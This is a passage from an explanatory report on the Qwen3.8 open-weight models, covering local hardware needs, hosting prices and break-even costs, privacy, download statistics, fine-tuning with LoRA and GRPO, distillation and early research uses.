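Most people with one computer are better off with Qwen3.8-27B. At 4 bits, it needs 17 to 19 GB of memory, so it runs on a graphics card or Mac with 24 GB. Migdał's 17 GB file left room on a 24 GB card for about 64,000 tokens of context. The 2-bit version needs 11 to 13 GB, the 8-bit version 31 GB and the original 56 GB. Unlike the large download, the 27B model accepts images and lets users turn its reasoning off.

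Qwen3.8 27B is a dense model, so the computer reads all 17 GB of it for each token. The smallest version of the large model requires three times as much. AMD reports up to 24.5 tokens a second on its Ryzen AI Max+ 395 processor and 51.8 on a 32 GB Radeon card. The Ryzen processor reads about 256 GB a second, enough for only 15 tokens, so AMD probably used speculative decoding to reach 24.5. On a Mac with an M5 Max chip, a 52,740-token answer took 27 minutes (Hugging Face's *Qwen3.8 27B MTPLX Bare Speed*).

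The quality gap between the original models is fairly small on some tests. Qwen reports 89.2 percent on GPQA Diamond for the 27B model, while NVIDIA measured 92.6 for the 2.4-trillion-parameter one. A 1-bit version could easily lose more than that difference, so the small model in 4 bits may well give better answers than the large one in 1 bit, and much faster. The small model is also reliable enough for unattended chores. TerminalBytes' *Run Qwen3.8 27B locally* (2026) describes using it for ten days on a Mac Studio to summarize news feeds and to rename and file scanned documents.

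Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is an intermediate option for people with more memory. It needs at least 75 GB, or 112 GB for the 4-bit version, and runs well from ordinary memory (Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*). Qwen4-35B-A3B, released on 3 December, is a newer option for smaller machines. It generates about 127 tokens a second on a 24 GB RTX 3090, with an 11.5 GB lookup table in ordinary memory or on an SSD (InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here*).

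## Hosting providers, their prices and the cost of running it oneself

At least ten companies besides Alibaba have sold access to Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Seven of them charge the same prices as Alibaba for input and output. Renting hardware to run the model can be cheaper, but only for a customer who uses it heavily.

### Who sells access

A hosting provider runs the weights on its own GPUs, while a router only passes requests to a host and handles the bill. In its launch post, NVIDIA sent readers to the hosts DeepInfra, DigitalOcean, Fireworks AI and Modal, and to the router OpenRouter. vLLM's developers thanked DigitalOcean and Together AI for early testing.

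Modal had its service ready on release day. Its engineers worked with Qwen beforehand and trained their own draft model for speculative decoding, with extra training data for tool use (Bhatt, Ting and colleagues, in *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B now available on Modal*). Modal offered the service only "for the next month", but it was still running in late November, when Artificial Analysis tracked it alongside Fireworks, DigitalOcean and Alibaba. At about the same time, the router Opper listed DeepInfra, Novita and two hosts in the European Union, Lyceum and TensorX. OpenRouter listed SiliconFlow and Venice.

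CloudPrice, a price comparison site, listed Together AI's service in early September, but none of those three November lists included it. Together AI may have dropped the model, or may just not sell it through those routers.

These are the prices per million tokens, mostly from November. Together AI's are from September, and DeepInfra's context length and format are from its launch page. Dashes mark missing figures.

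| Host | Input | Cached input | Output | Context length in tokens | Format | Wait for the answer to begin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | $2.00 | $0.25 | $6.00 | – | – | 121 seconds |
| Fireworks | $2.00 | $0.25 | $6.00 | – | – | 26 seconds |
| Modal | $2.00 | $0.25 | $6.00 | – | – | 26 seconds |
| DigitalOcean | $2.00 | $0.20 | $6.00 | 262,144 | NVFP4 | 60 seconds |
| DeepInfra | $2.00 | $0.20 | $6.00 | 262,144 | 4-bit | – |
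| Novita | $2.00 | $0.25 | $6.00 | about 1 million | – | – |
| SiliconFlow | $2.00 | $0.25 | $6.00 | about 1.05 million | FP8 | – |
| Venice | $2.00 | $0.25 | $6.00 | – | – | – |
| Together AI | $2.50 | $0.50 | $6.25 | 1,010,000 | – | – |
| Lyceum and TensorX | $2.50 | $0.63 | $6.00 | – | – | – |

Providers that charge the same price can offer quite different services. SiliconFlow uses 8-bit weights and accepts about four times as much text as DigitalOcean, which uses 4-bit weights. DigitalOcean kept to the native context length so that the model would fit on one server (Skelton, 2026, *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B is now available on DigitalOcean Inference Engine*). Novita doesn't say which number format it uses.

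The model names can also be misleading. DigitalOcean's customers request "qwen3.8-max" but get the text-only released weights. Fireworks sells both the released weights and the fuller model. Fireworks' *Qwen 3.8 Max* (2026) presumably describes the fuller model, since it says the model accepts images and the company created the page on 5 August, a week before the weights came out. CloudPrice lists a separate Fireworks entry for the released weights.

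DigitalOcean discloses more about its service than most hosts do. Skelton reports that its 4-bit version scored 88 percent on GPQA Diamond, while Qwen reports 92.6 percent for the hosted model. DigitalOcean's test setup may explain much of the gap, because Artificial Analysis measured 93.5 percent for the released weights and other tests of 4-bit versions came out close to the original. Skelton calls the result indicative only and suggests asking every host for its number format, its hardware, a quality test of the version it runs and dated speed measurements. Few other hosts publish all of this.

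### List prices hardly moved

By late November, competition among hosts had barely lowered prices, although *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* had predicted that it would. Alibaba launched the hosted model at $2 for input, $0.25 for cached input and $6 for output per million tokens, and other hosts ended up charging nearly the same.

At first, DeepInfra undercut Alibaba by 10 percent on input and output. On 13 August it charged $1.80 per million tokens for input, $0.18 for cached input and $5.40 for output. By early September it had raised its input and output prices to $2 and $6, and only its cached input was still cheaper than Alibaba's. DigitalOcean also undercut Alibaba only on cached input. The lower cached price saves little. For a mix of seven cached tokens, two new input tokens and one output token, Artificial Analysis calculates an average of $1.14 per million at DigitalOcean and $1.18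 at Fireworks.

In mid-November, one host on OpenRouter listed Qwen3.8-Max at $2.50 for input and $7.50 for output, with a 20 percent discount that matched Alibaba's price of $2 and $6. Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max with lower API prices by then, but ten days later the hosts on OpenRouter still charged $2 and $6 for Qwen3.8-Max.

DeepInfra offered the largest discount, but on the hosted model rather than the released weights. When Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max, DeepInfra sold the hosted model under the label "Partner" for $1.65 and $4.95, about 17 percent below Alibaba's prices. Alibaba itself sells the released weights at half price for batch jobs, which customers submit in bulk and collect later.

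Hosts have competed more on speed than on price. On 26 November, the four hosts on OpenRouter produced 36, 40, 106 and 111 tokens a second, so a customer could get answers more than twice as fast for the same price. The host at 40 is probably Alibaba, because only that entry has an extra charge for writing to the cache.

Prices may have stayed up partly because high speed is expensive to provide. A GPU does less total work when it serves fewer users faster, so a host that promises 100 tokens a second has to leave some capacity unused.

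Licence payments could also have limited how far providers could cut prices. DeepInfra's price increase is consistent with this explanation, but equally with the end of an introductory offer.

### What customers on OpenRouter pay

Most customers pay far less than $2 for input because agents keep sending the same conversation back. OpenRouter publishes each host's share of the tokens, the portion of input that came from its cache and the average input price. Weighting the hosts by their share gives these overall figures:

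| Date | Hosts | Share of the busiest host | Input read from cache | Average price per million input tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 November | 4 | 68% | 87% | $0.47 |
| 22 November | 5 | 59% | 81% | $0.58 |
| 26 November | 4 | 53% | 70% | $0.77 |

The average price customers paid rose by more than 60 percent in nine days, although no host raised its list price, because more of the traffic went to hosts with lower cache rates. On 26 November, the host with the highest cache rate, 92 percent, handled only 4 percent of the tokens. Hosts can't read each other's caches, so when a conversation moves to a new host, the customer pays full price again for everything said so far. Customers with long agent runs would probably do better to stay with one host, which OpenRouter lets them do.

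The choice of hosting providers can change. According to OpenRouter, Fireworks joined the list between 17 and 22 November, and Novita had left it by the 26th.

### Licence agreements

No host appears to have disclosed a licence agreement with Alibaba for Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Some of them almost certainly need one because their revenue is above the licence's $50 million threshold. DigitalOcean's revenue is far above it, but Skelton's launch post doesn't mention an agreement.

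Fireworks announced that Alibaba had licensed it to run Qwen 3.7 Plus, whose weights were never public and which customers can't export. Fireworks said that Qwen 3.7 Max would follow. The two companies therefore had an arrangement for closed models before August, which could explain how Fireworks was able to offer Qwen 3.8 Max two days after its launch. The arrangement also makes an agreement for the released weights more likely, though Fireworks hasn't announced one.

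### What a rented GPU has to earn

A host makes money if a GPU's work sells for more than the GPU costs. The same calculation tells a customer when renting hardware is cheaper than paying by the token. Assume eight input tokens for each output token, roughly the mix in the main speed tests, and no caching:

1. Eight input tokens at $2 per million and one output token at $6 average (8 × 2 + 6) ÷ 9 = $2.44 per million tokens.
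2. With 128 simultaneous requests, vLLM's developers measured 2,170 tokens a second per GPU, or 7.8 million an hour. At Alibaba's price, that is worth about $19.
3. Their best layout, on 16 GPUs, reached up to 4,300 tokens a second. That is 15.5 million an hour, worth about $38.

A calculation from DigitalOcean's own measurements comes close to the lower figure. With 256 simultaneous requests, each with about 1,080 tokens of input and 128 of output, its service generated 1,937 tokens a second. At list prices, that would bring in about $160 an hour, or $20 per GPU if a single eight-GPU server handled all the requests. The close match may be partly luck, because DigitalOcean doesn't say how many servers it used and the test hadn't yet reached the system's limit.

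The B300 is the natural GPU for the comparison. Thunder Compute (2026), a company that rents out GPUs itself, collected public on-demand prices in October. Narahari (2026), in *B300 Rental Cost in 2026*, gives a market median of $8.31 an hour for August. The last two columns show how busy the GPU has to be, on average over day and night, for its work to be worth the rent:

| Where the GPU comes from | Price per GPU-hour | Break-even load at 2,170 tokens/s | Break-even load at 4,300 tokens/s |
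| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modal | $7.10 | 37% | 19% |
| Market median | $8.31 | 44% | 22% |
| Runpod | $8.99 | 47% | 24% |
| Nebius | $9.50 | 50% | 25% |
| Oracle Cloud | $15.00 | 79% | 40% |
| AWS | $17.80 | 93% | 47% |

At the median price, a well-run host can make a good profit on a busy service. On AWS, with the simpler layout, it would barely cover the rent. Large hosts usually pay less than on-demand prices because they sign long contracts or own their GPUs. But they also pay staff and keep spare servers, and they may owe Alibaba a share. If that share were 30 percent, the most that Moonshot reportedly asks for, the $19 would fall to about $13.

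The listed prices may be hard to get. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a GPU cluster in 2026 to buying drugs.

### When the server isn't full

One server with eight B300s costs about $66 an hour at the median price, or $1,600 a day. The same money buys about 650 million tokens from Alibaba at the eight-to-one mix. A company that uses fewer tokens than that each day pays less with the API.

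Most companies also don't work around the clock. If a team fills its server for 50 hours a week and leaves it idle for the other 118, each GPU's work at 2,170 tokens a second is worth $5.70 an hour averaged over the week, which is less than the rent. At 4,300 tokens a second it is worth $11.30, but reaching that speed takes a second server, and the team has to keep both full.

Turning the server off at night solves this problem if the rental allows it. It doesn't help on Amazon's SageMaker HyperPod, because customers have to reserve the B300 servers in advance (HKU SPACE's *Deploying Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod with vLLM*, a copy of Amazon's guide). The guide says a new deployment takes 15 to 30 minutes to load, which would be tolerable once a day.

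At moderate use, running the model on a server costs more than using the API, even counting only the hours the server is on. Amazon's engineers tested one B300 server with 32 simultaneous requests, each with 1,024 tokens of input and 1,024 of output. This load is equivalent to 32 people or agents who never pause. The best timings imply about 1,900 output tokens a second for the whole server. At Alibaba's API prices, an hour's input and output would cost about $55, compared with $66 for the server at the median price and $142 at AWS's on-demand rate.

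A single user is much further from breaking even. In vLLM's test with one request at a time, eight GPUs did work worth less than $8 an hour. Speculative decoding could raise this to around $20, but only if the user sent a new request the moment each answer ended.

### How caching changes the result

Caching can help or hurt a host, depending on the workload. If 80 percent of the input in the eight-to-one example comes from the cache, the average price drops from $2.44 to $1.20 per million tokens. If the GPU generated output no faster than before, its hourly earnings would drop from $19 to about $9. But caching also reduces the time spent processing prompts, which might raise hourly earnings to $13, judging by LMSYS's prefill speeds. The host would then need to keep its GPUs about 60 percent busy to cover the median rent.

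Long agent runs seem to earn the host more. Artificial Analysis's run of the September snapshot used 97 input tokens per output token. At a cache rate of 92 percent, similar to the best on OpenRouter, only about seven of those would be new. The GPU would process about as much new text as in the eight-to-one test, but the host would also collect $0.25 per million for the other 90, which are cached. The GPU could then earn about $37 an hour instead of $19. The real figure would be lower, since very long conversations use more memory and the GPU can serve fewer users at once.

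The customer in this example pays an average of $0.44 per million tokens, so the $1,600 for a day's server rental would buy 3.6 billion tokens. That is a lot to use in a day, even for a company with many agents.

### Older GPUs

GPUs that are cheaper per hour can cost far more per token. Hyperstack's *Deploy Qwen3.8 Max on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.4T Inference* (2026) describes a test of the FP8 version on 64 of Nvidia's older H100 GPUs. At a discounted rate for spare capacity, each GPU cost $2 an hour, or $128 an hour for all 64. With 32 simultaneous requests, the cluster generated 81.6 tokens a second, which works out at about $436 per million output tokens, more than 70 times Alibaba's price.

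This was a first attempt, and the setup could be improved. The software had no tuned settings for this combination of model and GPU, speculative decoding was off, and the servers communicated over Ethernet. The cluster also had room for 541 requests at once, so 32 was a light load. But getting near $6 would take an enormous improvement.

Hyperstack charges almost the same, $127.68 an hour, for a cluster of 32 H200s. Either cluster costs nearly twice the median price of a server with eight B300s. Loading the software and weights on the H100s added $12 to $21 each time they were started, and each of the eight servers had to download 2.5 TB before the first launch.

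Vultr might be a better deal. It advertises newer B200 GPUs from $3.50 an hour, so the two servers in its guide would cost $56 an hour. At 23,000 tokens a second, the highest speed on its chart, the tokens would be worth about $200 an hour at the eight-to-one mix. However, Vultr doesn't give the mix it tested, and starting prices often require a long commitment.

### Privacy and location

Hyperstack sells these clusters, but it says that control and privacy justify their cost, rather than a lower price per token. Users who run the model on rented or owned servers don't have to send their prompts to Alibaba or any other model company. Amazon makes the same argument in its guide and keeps the example service off the public internet.

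A customer can get part of this benefit from a third-party host. Opper describes all six hosts on its list as keeping no customer data and not training on it. According to Deepak Gupta's model directory, Alibaba doesn't train on API data by default either, but it offers no zero-retention option and doesn't publish how long it keeps data. Alibaba also won't sign the contract that US health privacy law generally requires before a hospital can send patient records to an outside company. A US hospital that wanted to use the model on those records would have to find a host that will sign one, or run the model itself.

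Opper's entries show why customers should check more than the label. Lyceum, Modal and TensorX cache content for reuse, and the subcontractors of Fireworks and Lyceum may be able to read what customers send. A temporary cache can be compatible with a promise to keep nothing, since hosts need one to offer cheap cached input, but a bank or a law firm would want to know how long the content stays there.

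Alibaba offers processing in the EU, the US, Japan and Singapore as well as China, so customers who want their data processed outside China can still use it. Those who don't want a Chinese company to handle their data anywhere need another host. In the EU they can use Lyceum or TensorX through Opper, while OpenRouter has no EU-only option for this model. The two European hosts cost about 18 percent more than Alibaba at the eight-to-one mix. The difference is 31 percent with the heavily cached mix that Artificial Analysis uses, because they charge two and a half times as much as Alibaba for cached input.

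No named company appears to have said publicly that it runs Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B on its own machines for privacy. Some may well do so, since companies with sensitive data have little reason to announce it.

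## What developers did with the weights

Few people downloaded Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B in its first weeks, and most people who used it went through hosting providers. Only one group appears to have published results from training the full model further. Developers did much more with the smaller Qwen3.8-27B.

### Downloads in the first weeks

Hugging Face displays how often people and programs downloaded a model in the past month. These counts are from August and early September:

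| Repository | Date | Downloads | Likes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen's original files, 2.4T model | 12 August | 978 | 436 |
| Red Hat AI's NVFP4 version, 2.4T model | 18 August | 53 | – |
| Unsloth's GGUF files, 2.4T model | 21 August | 18,100 | 106 |
| NVIDIA's NVFP4 version, 2.4T model | 30 August | 381 | – |
| dudeman2512's FP8 version, 2.4T model | 3 September | 137 | – |
| Unsloth's GGUF files, 27B model | 21 August | 5.8 million | 2,480 |
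| Unsloth's NVFP4 version, 27B model | 21 August | 1.01 million | 323 |

The two sets of GGUF files allow the fairest comparison because they have the same publisher and format, and their downloads were counted on the same date. The 27B files had about 320 times as many downloads as the other set, although they had been available for two fewer days.

Very large models normally get a small share of downloads on Hugging Face. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) summarizes a report that Hugging Face published about its platform on 14 August. It says models with over 100 billion parameters account for 1 percent of all downloads to date, and models with under 1 billion account for 83 percent. According to the analyst firm theCUBE Research, 85.6 percent of models have fewer than 200 downloads in total. Qwen's repository passed 200 on its first day.

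Many of the first 978 downloads were probably not complete copies. The original files take up 4.9 TB, so 978 complete copies would total about 4,800 TB, and most would have gone to people with no way to run the model. Large GGUF models are also split into many files, which could inflate Unsloth's figure if the site counts each file.

Likes are a better sign of interest than of use. Qwen's repository had almost one like for every two downloads, while the 27B GGUF files had one for every 2,300. The AI Wire reports that people and programs downloaded all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that helps software search text, 1.55 billion times in seven months, but it has only 5,156 likes.

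Kimi K3 seems to have no public download count for the same weeks, so it's unclear which of the two giant models more people downloaded.

### What a download count misses

Download counts can understate how much a model is used. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, gives one reason: a company can download a model once and serve thousands of customers from that copy. Cloud services may also keep their own copies, and some users download from ModelScope instead. Other errors make the counts too high, especially for small models. Automated tests may fetch the same model every time they run, and bots add more downloads.

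The 2025 study *Economies of Open Intelligence* used internal Hugging Face data with repeat downloads removed, and described the public download counts as less precise. *The ATOM Report* still found that the public counts correlated strongly with the other available usage data.

Both kinds of error favor the 27B model. It is small enough to run in automated tests and on home computers, while most users of the 2.4T model never download it. The factor of 320 is therefore a poor measure of how much each model is used.

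### The 3 billion downloads

In mid-August, Alibaba announced that its models had passed 3 billion downloads. This figure covers the entire Qwen family of more than 460 open models. The 18,100 downloads of Unsloth's large GGUF files would be less than 0.001% of it.

Published accounts disagree about the period in which Alibaba's models reached 3 billion downloads. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, counts the downloads over the past six months. A China Daily article, republished by CCPIT as *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), describes 3 billion as the cumulative total across all platforms. The cumulative total is more plausible, because Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026, and other sites would have had to add roughly another billion in half a year to reach 3 billion in six months.

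The number of derived models also mostly reflects earlier releases. Hugging Face counted 151,448 models based on Qwen. According to a Hugging Face passage quoted by Constellation Research, developers added 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of the year, before any Qwen3.8 weights were available.

Such counts can include models that nobody has changed. The user Rab007, for example, has a repository with the same name and model card as Qwen's. Most known derivatives of the 2.4T model are quantized conversions, which change the number format of the weights but add no new training.

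### How LoRA makes training affordable

Fully training a model adjusts all its weights. A common setup needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because it stores the weight, the direction to change it in, and running averages that smooth the changes. For 2.42 trillion parameters, that is about 39 TB. It would take at least 135 GPUs with 288 GB of memory each just to hold this data.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to some of the matrices:

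W′ = W + s × B × A

W is the original matrix, W′ is the one the model now uses, and s is a fixed scale. A and B are long, thin matrices, and the rank is the number of rows in A, which equals the number of columns in B. In one of Qwen's ordinary attention layers, the output matrix has 8,192 × 16,384 weights, or 134 million. At rank 32, B is 8,192 × 32 and A is 32 × 16,384. Together they have about 786,000 weights, or 0.6 percent as many as the output matrix.

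The trainer needs gradients and running averages only for A and B. But every token still has to pass through the whole model, so LoRA saves far more memory than computation. It also can't make every possible change to a matrix, since a rank-32 addition can alter it in only 32 independent directions.

Individuals can fine-tune the 27B model with LoRA. In *qwen3.8 27b merged*, DanielTobi0 describes training 109 million added parameters, 0.4 percent of the total, on 236 examples.

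### The Miles experiment

The SGLang team trained the 2.4T model on release day with Miles, its reinforcement learning software. LMSYS reports that the run used 64 GB300 GPUs and rank-32 additions to the attention matrices. Based on the dimensions on the model card, the run trained about 60 million parameters if only the ordinary attention layers had additions, or up to about 270 million if the DeltaNet layers had them too, in either case roughly 0.01 percent of the model or less.

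The team used GRPO, a method that compares several answers to the same question. In outline, it works like this:

1. A 4-bit copy of the model writes a group of answers to a math problem.
2. The software gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. It compares each reward with the group's average and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation.
4. A 16-bit copy of the model adjusts the LoRA matrices to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.
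5. The 4-bit copy receives the new LoRA matrices, and the process starts again.

Suppose six answers in a group of eight are correct. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a score of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Both copies shared the same 64 GPUs, which have about 18.4 TB of memory in total. One 16-bit copy and one 4-bit copy take up 6.3 TB, leaving room for more 4-bit copies and working memory. Full training in the common setup wouldn't have fit in that memory. At the median rental price for B300s, 64 similar GPUs would cost about $530 an hour, which a company could afford but most hobbyists could not.

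The 4-bit copy generates the answers, but the 16-bit copy is trained on them as if it had generated them. If the two copies' probabilities drifted apart, the updates would become less reliable. LMSYS measured this gap as a KL divergence and found that it stayed flat while the rewards and test scores rose steadily.

LMSYS's results are good evidence that the software works on a model of this size, but weak evidence that the training made the model more useful. The only test was GSM8K, on which the model had already scored between about 90 and 97 percent before this training. If a model gets 95 percent of its answers right, about two-thirds of the groups of eight answers will be entirely correct, and the model will learn nothing from them. The improvement may have come partly from learning to finish within a length limit or to write answers in the expected format. LMSYS published no results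 on harder tasks or on whether the model got worse at anything else.

### Other ways to train the full model

NVIDIA supports full training and LoRA in NeMo AutoModel, its library for training existing models. The library reads Qwen's files without converting them, and companies can serve the trained model with NVIDIA's NIM software. NVIDIA's launch post has no results from training Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B with the library.

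Customers had few ways to pay another company to fine-tune the model. On 10 September, Fireworks offered the released weights on dedicated GPUs but listed fine-tuning as "not supported".

The draft models that Modal and SGLang's developers trained for speculative decoding may be the most widely used additions to the model, because a service can use them for every answer.

### Small models trained on its answers

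Distillation is a cheaper way to benefit from a large model. A developer collects its answers, including the written reasoning, and trains a small model to imitate them. For example, empero-ai made *Qwen3.8 4B* by training all the weights of Qwen3.5-4B on about 45,000 answers from the 2.4T model. Despite its name, the 4B model isn't a Qwen release.

Accuracy rose from 35.4 to 55.3 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but fell from 85.0 to 78.5 percent on GSM8K, a drop too large to be due to chance.

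The MMLU gain is also less impressive than it looks. The original model scored 35.4 percent, where guessing would give about 25 percent, which is surprisingly low for a model that solves 85 percent of math problems. It may often have failed to finish or to give its answer in a form the test software could read. If so, distillation mainly trained it to finish its answers and format them correctly.

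Developers don't need the weights for this kind of training. North-ML1's *Qwen3.8 Smol uo*, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, was online by 10 August, two days before Qwen released the weights. North-ML1 trained it on a dataset called "qwen3.8-max-distillation-50k", so the answers presumably came from the hosted model. North-ML1 offered to rename or delete the model if Qwen objected. Developers also add other models' abilities to Qwen. TeichAI's *Qwen3.8 27B Fable Distill LoRA* appears from its name to be an attempt to teach the 27B model to answer like Anthropic's Fable.

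It isn't clear how many people use these versions. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) includes Empero-ai's distilled 4B model in a survey of many models, so at least that one has reached researchers.

### Research and products

No research paper appears to say clearly that its authors ran the 2.4T weights on their own machines. The closest is *RealCLI* (2026), which tests how well people and AI agents work together on the command line. It describes the Qwen model as open-weight, with 2.4 trillion parameters, but links to the Qwen3.8-Max announcement and doesn't specify which version the team used.

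*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a study of whether models notice insults disguised as politeness, must have used the hosted model for part of its work, because it tested Qwen3.8-Max with reasoning turned off, which the download doesn't allow. The model scored 63.4 with reasoning off or on low and 62.3 at the highest setting, a difference small enough to be chance. On a task like this, the download's compulsory reasoning would add a delay without an obvious benefit.

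The same team ran Qwen3.8-27B locally, as did several others:

- *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) studies how models weigh evidence. Its authors ran the 27B model on a single H100.
- *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* covers ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Its authors trained the 27B model further and ran Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a community version of vLLM for older Nvidia GPUs.
- *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) includes both of these smaller models.

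Cost is the obvious reason, since a university group is more likely to have one H100 than a server that can hold the large model.

*J-tau* (2026), a Japanese test of agents that use tools, includes Kimi K3 but only older Qwen models, the Qwen3.5 series with up to 397 billion parameters. Timing is a simpler explanation for this than a preference for K3. The paper also uses GLM-5.2 instead of GLM-5.3, so the team may have chosen its models after K3's release in late July and before Qwen3.8-Max's in August.

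Besides the hosting providers, the clearest early adopters were chip makers. On 13 August, TMTPost's *阿里巴巴开源Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B，众智FlagOS社区同步完成多芯片适配* reported that FlagOS, an open-source project for running AI on different chips, had adapted the weights to hardware from nine companies and checked the accuracy. The nine companies include Nvidia, Huawei, Moore Threads and Alibaba's own chip unit, T-Head. The report shows that the model runs on these chips, but it gives no speeds, so it doesn't show whether the model is practical for a busy service.

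No maker of coding tools appears to have announced a product built specifically on the released weights. Some may use them through a hosting provider without saying so.

### Problems developers ran into

Qwen's repository had 16 discussion threads on launch day. In one, users thanked Qwen and joked about running the model on a GTX 1060, a graphics card from 2016. Someone replied that it would work with "some inexpensive RAM, about 3 TiB". That much RAM would be enough for the FP8 version but not for the original files.

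The documentation points to some more practical problems:

- **Slow starts:** The sample command from vLLM allows an hour for the server to start. A crash or a wrong setting can therefore be expensive on rented GPUs.
- **Repetition:** Qwen recommends raising a setting called the presence penalty if the model repeats itself endlessly, but warns that a high value can make it mix languages and perform slightly worse.
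- **Longer conversations:** By default, the model keeps its reasoning from earlier messages. Unsloth notes that the same feature in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next may improve accuracy but uses more tokens.
- **Conflicting instructions:** NVIDIA's launch post lists a "high" reasoning level where Qwen's model card has "medium". Developers should follow Qwen's card.

Users of the 27B model have also complained about hours of reasoning that ended without a result. The large model could have the same fault, but these complaints aren't evidence that it does.

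### Whether later models drew users away

No public usage data appear to show whether users left Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B for later open models such as GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 4 or Amazon's Ergo. Download counts can't show this because they don't fall when a company stops using the model. Monthly totals of tokens served by each host would be much better evidence. OpenRouter customers were still using the model in late November, but the published shares show only how traffic was divided among hosts, not whether total traffic was rising or falling.

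Qwen's own Flash-Next was probably Qwen3.8-Max's strongest competitor among people who wanted to run a model themselves. It accepts images and needs less than a fifth as much memory as the smallest Qwen3.8-Max file. Unsloth found that a 75 GB version of Flash-Next chose the same next token as the original 80 percent of the time, and a 111 GB version 92 percent. A 128 GB workstation could run either version without reading from disk, but none of the Qwen3.8-Max files, so many Flash-Next users were probably never potential users of the larger model.
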